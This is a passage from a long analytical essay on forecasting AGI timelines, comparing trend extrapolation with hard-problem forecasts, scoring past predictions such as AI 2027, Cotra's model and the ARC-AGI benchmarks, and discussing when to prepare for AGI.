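Forecasters disagree about how much time would pass between finding a new paradigm and reaching AGI. Alexander expects little disruption. He thinks companies will stay with LLMs as long as spending more on them keeps producing better results. If that stops, they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and progress will continue from where it left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

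He also applies Lindy's Law to the trend itself. If the scaling era began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two years and a 30% chance within the next three. Combining the 30% with his 25% chance of a new paradigm gives a little under a one-in-four chance that scaling stalls within three years and nothing replaces it in that time. This calculation treats the two events as independent, but he expects a stall to make companies search much harder for a new paradigm.

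If companies avoid risky new designs while LLMs are improving, they aren't searching hard for them, so the years since 2017 are a poor measure of how much effort has gone into the search. The existing ideas are also mostly untested at scale. Alexander's own example of the aircraft speed record shows how a series of new technologies can end. Jets replaced propellers and then got faster, but the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no one had enough reason to pay for the next technology. AI companies have much stronger reasons to keep paying, at least for now.

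Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects much more abrupt progress. He doesn't think LLMs will ever reach superintelligence. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet, and that once someone does, a single gaming graphics card may be enough to train a human-level system. He expects superintelligence within two years of the first impressive results, with no more than about 30 person-years of research in between.

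Byrnes argues that LLMs became useful early because they copy what people have written, which gives them human-level answers long before they could work those answers out themselves. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks almost all the hard work would be over by the time such a system could do anything that LLMs can't. Until then, it would look like an obscure research project, and there would be no trend to extrapolate.

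Critics reply that a worse version of any method usually comes first. People would probably combine an early brain-like system with LLMs, so it would add to the existing trend before replacing it. They add that evolution built the brain through many small changes, each of which had to be useful at the time. Simple ideas can also take years to get right, as the core of a modern LLM did, though one could explain it in about thirty pages. Byrnes accepts that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but gives a few examples, including Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

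The critics are more convincing about how technologies usually develop, and Byrnes's figure for computing depends on contested guesses about what the brain does. But one of Alexander's own points supports Byrnes. If companies can quickly give a new method all the computing they built for LLMs, it could go from a small experiment to the largest training run in the world within months. LLMs took years to grow that much, so there is no obvious reason to expect their successor to improve at the same rate.

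Byrnes is sceptical about LLMs, but his view can imply an earlier arrival of AGI than Alexander's. Suppose scaling stalls in 2030, when AGI is still five years of normal progress away, and someone finds a new paradigm in 2035. If Alexander is right, AGI arrives around 2040, after five years of visibly rising scores. If Byrnes is right, it arrives by 2037, and nobody could tell from the scores in 2035 that it was close.

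## How past forecasts of both kinds turned out

It could take another decade to find out whether Alexander or Byrnes is right about the next paradigm, but many AI forecasts made since the 1950s can already be checked. Extrapolation has worked fairly well for predicting a year or so ahead when people were already measuring the quantity. It has done much worse at predicting when AI would do something new, with some forecasts too early and others too late. Forecasters who started from unsolved problems often identified a real weakness, but several expected it to last much longer than it did.

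### Why the record is weak evidence

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to score AI forecasts systematically. Of the 257 predictions it used, going back to 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The dates often differed by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. One explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before retiring. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

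Fifteen of the dates had already passed without human-level AI. These failed forecasts had put it about as many years away as the rest did, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer forecasts had the same flaws. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the similarity doesn't show that the newer forecasts were wrong. If someone said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away, that date won't arrive until 2030.

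Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached their forecasts, not whether they were experts. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of forecasts were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. This may be partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

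The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people retell the spectacular failures and forget the forecasts that came roughly true. Other forecasts are hard to score. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge.

The table below covers specific, dated forecasts. I​t isn't a random sample, so counting the successes wouldn't measure how accurate either method is.

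| Method | Forecaster | Evidence | Prediction | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Herbert Simon, 1965 | Early programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Much too early |
| Trend | Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Growth of computing power, compared with the brain | Human-level AI in 2029 | Unresolved |
| Trend | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Software that followed programmers' rules | Computers will do best at tasks people can specify precisely | Too cautious |
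| Trend | Elon Musk, 2019 | Improvement in Tesla's driving software | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Much too early |
| Trend | Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Trends in spending, chips and algorithms | Transformative AI around 2050 (median) | Unresolved, but algorithms improved faster than she assumed |
| Trend | Superforecasters, 2022 | Past AI results | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did so in July 2025 |
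| Trend | Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | Tasks that existing AI could help with | AI adds about 0.7% to economic output in ten years | Unresolved until 2034 |
| Trend | *AI 2027*, 2025 | Time horizons, computing and AI's effect on research | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Unresolved, with most measured quantities behind schedule |
| Hard problem | Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Chess seemed to need general intelligence | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong by 1997 |
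| Hard problem | Yann LeCun, 2022 | Text leaves out everyday physics | No model trained on text will learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong within about a year |
| Hard problem | François Chollet, 2024 | LLMs did badly at unfamiliar puzzles | Larger LLMs alone won't solve ARC-AGI | Right about pre-training, but reasoning models soon did well |
| Hard problem | Gary Marcus, 2025 | LLMs' unreliability | No system will do more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Seems to have held |

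### Extrapolations that ran ahead of events

Herbert Simon had helped write some of the first AI programs, and within about a decade the field had gone from nothing to proving theorems in logic. But as with the microworlds, these programs worked on neat problems that someone had already put into a form a computer could search. Simon had impressive results but no measure of how much closer each one had brought machines to doing ordinary jobs.

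Forecasts of self-driving cars failed even though the cars kept improving. In 2007, several driverless cars completed a course through a mock city in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and companies went on to invest billions. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, written in 2023, cars from Waymo and Cruise had by then driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but still weren't ready for general use. One had driven into wet concrete, and people had learned to disable others by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Engineers could hardly have listed such problems in advance, because they appeared only once the cars drove well enough to cover many miles.

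General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, five years later than Musk had predicted. By 2026, Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, though only within areas it had prepared for. The optimists of the 2010s were right that computers could drive in traffic, but they expected it years too early.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to score than most scenarios because it includes many numbers. It describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was only their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

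Kokotajlo's record gave some reason for confidence in *AI 2027*. In 2021, he had published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, describes it as almost entirely right. The errors it lists include American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which both came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so the post isn't an independent review.

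AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. Measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that leading AI companies would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real coding problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

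At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would stretch to 32, so the events the scenario sets in 2027 would begin around the end of that year and finish in mid-2029. But the 65% comes from averaging by category, and averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the underlying model, so growth in METR's 80% time horizon was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which of the two it is compared with.

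In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise could be because it no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result. It also acknowledged some clear misses. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects into one, as the scenario had described for mid-2026, and AI was not nearly as prominent a public concern as the scenario had described.

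METR's report on Anthropic then attributed perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

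This is a large change to base mainly on one report. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an AI of this kind is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He also complains that people didn't change their forecasts months earlier, since METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

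The group's forecasts had already moved in both directions. They got later during 2025, and then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them more than a year earlier after new models did well on METR's tasks. In August, Lifland wrote that his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the original model's estimate of December 2028. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027. Any grade given to *AI 2027* before its dates have passed is likely to change.

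More forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. A sceptic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. METR's estimate makes that prediction look doubtful, though "meaningfully" is open to interpretation.

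### Extrapolations that fell short

Erdil collected several forecasts that failed in the opposite way. In their 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could write rules for. This described most software at the time well, but neural networks soon learned many tasks that nobody knew how to write rules for. Frey and Osborne also expected computers to do best where people could measure success. That prediction has held up better, though for a different reason, since RL works best on tasks with checkable answers.

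By the late 2010s, the most successful AI systems learned from labelled examples, such as photographs marked with what they showed. Economists began to describe AI as "prediction machines" and expected it to make predictions cheap. The description was accurate, and it even fits language models, which predict the next word. But few people who heard this forecast concluded that computers would soon write essays and software.

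The 2016 list Erdil uses as an example was a table by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, in the *Harvard Business Review*. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought, then or in the near future. He was advising managers about the next few years, so it is a little unfair to treat this as a failed forecast for 2025. But someone who used his table to imagine AI a decade later would have pictured it doing the same tasks faster and more cheaply.

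In all three cases, people extrapolated from the kinds of task AI could do, rather than from a measured rate. Erdil chose these cases to support his argument against extrapolation. Simon's forecast shows that extrapolating this way can also make people too optimistic.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, then extrapolated spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to predict when someone could afford it. Alexander's later assessment, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, was that she had been close on spending and chip prices but had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. That is a large error, because over six years efficiency would grow about 5-fold at 30% a year and 729-fold at 200%.

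Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra had said she was least sure of this number. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that models generally beat experts' unaided judgement. However, a detailed model can still depend on one or two guesses. Because Cotra had written her guess down, people could at least see what had gone wrong.

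General forecasting skill hasn't prevented such errors. The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. In its 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

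Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on the economy may turn out to be another case, but it covers ten years, so nobody can score it yet. He started from studies suggesting that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed AI would save 30% of labour costs on these tasks, or about 15% of total costs, making each about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to the 0.7% he published.

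Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a slightly better language model, but objects that AI will learn to do tasks it can't do at all today. The result depends most on the share of tasks AI could affect and the share of those worth automating. If these were 50% and 80%, the same calculation would give 7%.

### Forecasts that named a hard problem

The clearest failures in this group came from people who thought a task required more understanding than it did. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Language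 models were soon answering questions about this correctly. LeCun's broader point, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, could still be right, since a model can answer such questions without being able to do physical tasks.

Marcus's forecast for 2025 did better. He and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had agreed on ten tasks for a bet about 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. Nobody seems to have shown one that did. His forecast was safer than Hofstadter's or LeCun's, because it covered one year and several of the tasks would be extraordinary achievements for a person.

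Optimists were also wrong about hard problems that year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2025, but none did. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

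If the proof holds up, it is a striking case, because Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem to show how hard breakthroughs are to date. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, and warned that forecasters who extrapolate grind have to show that no insight is needed. At the end of 2025 the hypothesis had been open for 166 years, so Alexander's formula would have given it a 0.6% chance of being solved within the next year. One surprise doesn't refute a formula, especially when people notice it because it was surprising, but this formula didn't account for AI doing mathematics.

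### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best test of a forecast based on a hard problem, because Chollet designed them around an ability he thought bigger models wouldn't acquire. Each puzzle in the first version, published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a pattern, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little. Chollet said even children could solve the puzzles.

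The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder. The third, released a year later, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions.

| Version | First scores by language models | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024), 76% (o3, December 2024), 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Below 5% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
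| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Chollet's forecast held for about five years. Models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but their score on ARC-AGI rose by only five points. At that rate, gaining the remaining 95 points would have taken another 76 years. OpenAI then used RL to train its o-series models to reason at length before answering, and o3 scored 76% six months after Chollet helped launch a million-dollar contest for the benchmark. Training o3 on some of the public example puzzles helped, but Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough.

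Chollet had therefore identified a real limit of pre-training, but it did not hold AI back for long. A forecaster who extended the flat scores would have made a much worse error than Chollet's. Someone who extrapolated AI progress in general would have been closest, though they couldn't have said where the improvement would come from. Whether "current methods" solved the puzzles depends on whether a language model that learned to reason through RL counts as a current method. Alexander complains about this ambiguity when people say AGI needs a new paradigm.

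Scores also stayed low for less time with each version. Language models took more than four years to do well on the first, about one year on the second and six months on the third. People who doubt that AGI is near can reply that researchers keep having to build new versions because the old ones turned out to require less than they had hoped. Chollet meant ARC-AGI as a minimum test that a general system would have to pass, and he never claimed that solving it would amount to AGI.

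GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the third version with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each state of the game and passes on its moves. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The 99.9% came from a harness that lets a model use context-management features its developer designed.

The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point gain came from better access to its own earlier thinking. Without that access, a model may have to work out again what a button does or what it was trying to achieve. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models, while the 99.9% score is a better guide to what a company could build with it. The gap also supports the idea that a substitute can make up for missing memory, at least in a short game. It provides little evidence about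 whether the same features would help an AI assistant improve over six months of work.

### More impressive, but how much more useful

In December 2025, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but were becoming useful at the slower rate expected by people with long timelines. He admitted that he would once have expected a model like Gemini 3 to automate half of knowledge work, and he used AI companies' revenue to show how far the model fell short of that. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argued that employers would pay trillions for AI that could replace them.

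A survey by AI Digest tests both halves of his claim. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to predict that year's AI results. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
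|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters expected large gains on every benchmark and mostly got them, so the first half of Patel's claim holds for 2025. Their one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may have come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI later audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that rejected some correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which makes a score of 88% hard to reach legitimately.

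Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that short timelines are right. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected them sooner. As Epoch points out, Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about how much a high score means, so both can forecast the scores correctly.

The revenue result is evidence against the second half of the claim, because even these unusually optimistic people predicted only about half of the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting number, but Epoch calculates that revenue grew 4.8-fold during the year, when many had assumed it would double or triple. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190*. That is $67 billion a year, more than double the combined annual rate of all three companies at the end of 2025.

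However, revenue can grow before customers have benefited much from what they are paying for. Other figures for 2026 fit Patel's view better. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

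MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code was only one limit on how much useful software people produced, as Amdahl's law would predict.

Patel's claim is therefore about half right, though that depends on how one measures usefulness. If the three companies' revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would pass $3 trillion in late 2028. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by four points every eight months, it would reach 100% around 2039.

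## Combining the two methods, and deciding when to act

A forecaster can use both the rising scores and the missing abilities by estimating when AI will master a benchmark, then adding the time it will still need to do the job that the benchmark imitates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses this approach, called benchmarks and gaps, as the second of its two methods for *AI 2027*. Because it deals with each gap explicitly, Lifland gives it significantly more weight than the other method, a time-horizon model.

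### From a benchmark to a real job

Lifland and Jurkovic started with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which people typically score 0.66 after eight hours' work. The best model in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts counted. They treated the benchmark as mastered at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, and it reached 1.5 during 2026.

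A model that masters RE-Bench has only worked on small programs, with clear instructions and a score to check its work against. For each way a superhuman coder's job is harder, Lifland and Jurkovic described a milestone and estimated how many extra months AI would need to reach it at its 2024 rate of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
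|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

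Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the simulation adds up the months between them. It draws the length of each gap from a wide range. When one gap is long, the others tend to be long too, since whatever makes one ability hard to achieve may make others hard. The simulation then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032.

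Only some of the inputs are measured, mainly the RE-Bench scores, the growth of time horizons and the falling cost of running models, and most of the others are judgements. To estimate how long the gap on vague instructions would take to close, Lifland guessed how far a model would fall back if it couldn't check its score, how much harder truly vague work is than work without that check, and how much of the gap the earlier milestones would already have covered. He asked the language model o3-mini to combine his ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right.

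Jurkovic had some data on the same gap from METR's results, in which models were about 15 months behind on messy tasks shorter than an hour and 7 months behind on longer ones. He still chose a median of 3 months, partly because he expected earlier milestones to close much of the gap.

Forecasters with data still need judgement. Lifland later found a mistake in how he had converted falling costs into months. Correcting it would have raised his 6.9-month estimate for cost and speed to between 8 months and almost two years, depending on which data he used.

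If the list leaves out a gap, the forecast is too early by however long that gap takes. The row for anything else allows for this, but Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess how much time to put in it without knowing what the missing gaps were. Lifland's 80% range was 1 to 30 months. With the distribution he used, this gives only about a 4% chance that everything he hadn't thought of would take more than five years at the 2024 pace. Patel thought human-level continual learning alone could take five to ten years. A superhuman coder may not need it, and AI could shorten the wait, but a forecaster who agrees with Patel should put much more time in that row.

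Omitting a gap of that size would matter more than the errors people have found in the model so far. In May 2025, Lifland moved his median to March 2030, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research. In December, he and Jurkovic reported a programming error that had exaggerated AI's interim effect on research and changed the median by about nine months.

### One forecast with two possibilities

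Adding up the time needed to close each gap works best when each seems likely to take only months. If one might need a breakthrough, a forecaster can make one forecast assuming the current trend is enough to reach AGI and another assuming it isn't, then weight each by its probability.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the chance of AGI by some year is 70% if the trend is enough and 25% if it isn't. The combined forecast is

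0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 47.5%

Now suppose there is a test that AI will pass next year with a probability of 0.8 if the trend is enough and 0.3 if it isn't. If AI passes, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the trend is enough from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

The chance of AGI by the chosen year then rises to about 58%. If AI fails, it drops to 35%.

| Result | Probability if the trend is enough | Probability if it isn't | Chance of AGI afterwards |
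|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test | 80% | 30% | 58% |
| AI fails the test | 20% | 70% | 35% |
| AI sets another benchmark record | 90% | 85% | 48% |

The benchmark record hardly changes the forecast because it was likely in both cases. Five such records would raise the forecast only to 51%, even if each counted as independent evidence. People who expect AGI soon and people who don't can therefore watch the same impressive results for years without getting much closer to agreement.

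The combined forecast also stays between 25% and 70% whatever the tests show, because the tests only help to decide which case is true. Someone who learns that AI is speeding up research in both cases has to change the 25% and the 70% as well.

Erdil used this kind of mixture in *AI Timelines*, his 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo. He gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra's median of 13 years. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

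Erdil's overall median was 40 years, although he gave Cotra's kind of model even odds. Her forecast had a median of 13 years, so at half weight it added only 25 percentage points to his forecast for that period. The other half of his mixture added little until much later.

### Which results would change people's minds

Kokotajlo then wrote a scenario that ended in superintelligence in 2026, and all three gave their probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage.

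| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A larger model can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Its developer trains it to be a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A still larger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| A model keeps learning new skills from its users' tasks | 90% | 75% | 30% |
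| AI does basically all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Everyone's odds of AGI rose by a factor of 2.4 to 3.9 when the scenario introduced a model that kept learning from its users' tasks, a larger increase than at any earlier stage. Continual learning is therefore worth watching, even for people who disagree about whether AGI requires it. But the scenario introduced other changes at the same time, including a doubling of researchers' productivity, so the increase may not be due to continual learning alone.

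Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% depended on his reading of the last stage as meaning that AI could do almost all the work of running an AI company. If AI could automate only the research, he would have raised his estimate slightly or not at all. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, such as METR's report on Anthropic, might therefore not persuade someone with his views that AI will soon do most other jobs.

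Erdil and Cotra agreed that better transfer learning would be important evidence, such as a model that trained on one genre of video game and then quickly learned a very different one. Erdil said seeing this would bring his forecast closer to Cotra's. She thought AI could speed up AI research without better transfer learning, because developers could give a model instincts for coding, much as evolution gave grizzly bears instincts for catching salmon.

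How much we can learn from such a test depends on whether the model has already been trained on similar games, and the same is true of GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3.

For the next few years, both sides can expect higher scores on tasks with checkable answers, longer time horizons on clean tasks and more revenue. Better evidence that the trend is enough would be a system that kept improving at one job for six months using only notes, or rapid growth in the 80% time horizon on companies' real work. If benchmark scores kept rising for several years without either, Bouchard's view would look much stronger.

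Cotra later shortened her forecast, mainly because agents' ability to do tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She also thought the gains were carrying over to real use after only a moderate delay, though she found this harder to judge. A sceptic could have predicted the higher scores but would have been less likely to predict the real use.

### Why there may be no agreed signal

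One could wait for such a result before preparing for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that no sign would convince everyone until AGI already existed.

Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. He thinks these students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. It has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

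He argued that there will be signs of AGI but no signal that everyone accepts, because people can always dispute what an AI result means. Deep Blue's win at chess taught people more about how little general intelligence chess requires than about how close AGI was. The announcements of AGI in September 2026 fit his prediction, since other researchers immediately disputed them.

Yudkowsky also distrusted experts who said that AGI was decades away. He thought they usually meant that they couldn't see how to build it with their current tools, and that it was already hard to do anything impressive with those tools. But tools improve, and he estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

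Even the people who make a breakthrough can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later.

Yudkowsky chose these examples to support his argument, and Simon and Musk made the opposite mistake. He accepts that people also say "fifty years" when something is fifty years away, but he argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is close or decades off.

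He once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores had recently been 50% to 60%, and a few months after the panel a new method reached about 70%.

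The panel's hesitation is a good reason to doubt its confidence about AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI was close. A researcher can be unsure which small task AI will master next and still have good reasons to think a much larger one is beyond it.

Experts can also be reasonable and still give no warning of a breakthrough. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Likewise, if a breakthrough has a 5% chance each year, the expected wait stays at 20 years until it happens. Anyone who waits for that estimate to fall before preparing will start too late.

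Waiting until researchers solve the hardest problem can leave even less time. Suppose they solve continual learning in January 2034, after every other necessary problem, and companies take a year to build the solution into their largest models. AGI then arrives in January 2035. If a government starts a five-year preparation programme when it hears about the solution, it will finish in 2039, four years after AGI arrives.

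Starting when only one problem is left is better but still risky. If researchers have a 10% chance of solving that problem each year, the average wait is ten years, but they have a 41% chance of solving it within five.

### What it costs to act too early

Preparing early can mean preparing for the wrong technology. Safety methods designed for LLMs might not work on the brain-like system that Byrnes expects, and a law written around today's companies might not cover the ones that build AGI. Some measures could backfire. Toby Ord warns that American limits on chip exports, which began in 2022, would give China 13 years to develop its own chip industry if AGI arrived in 2035.

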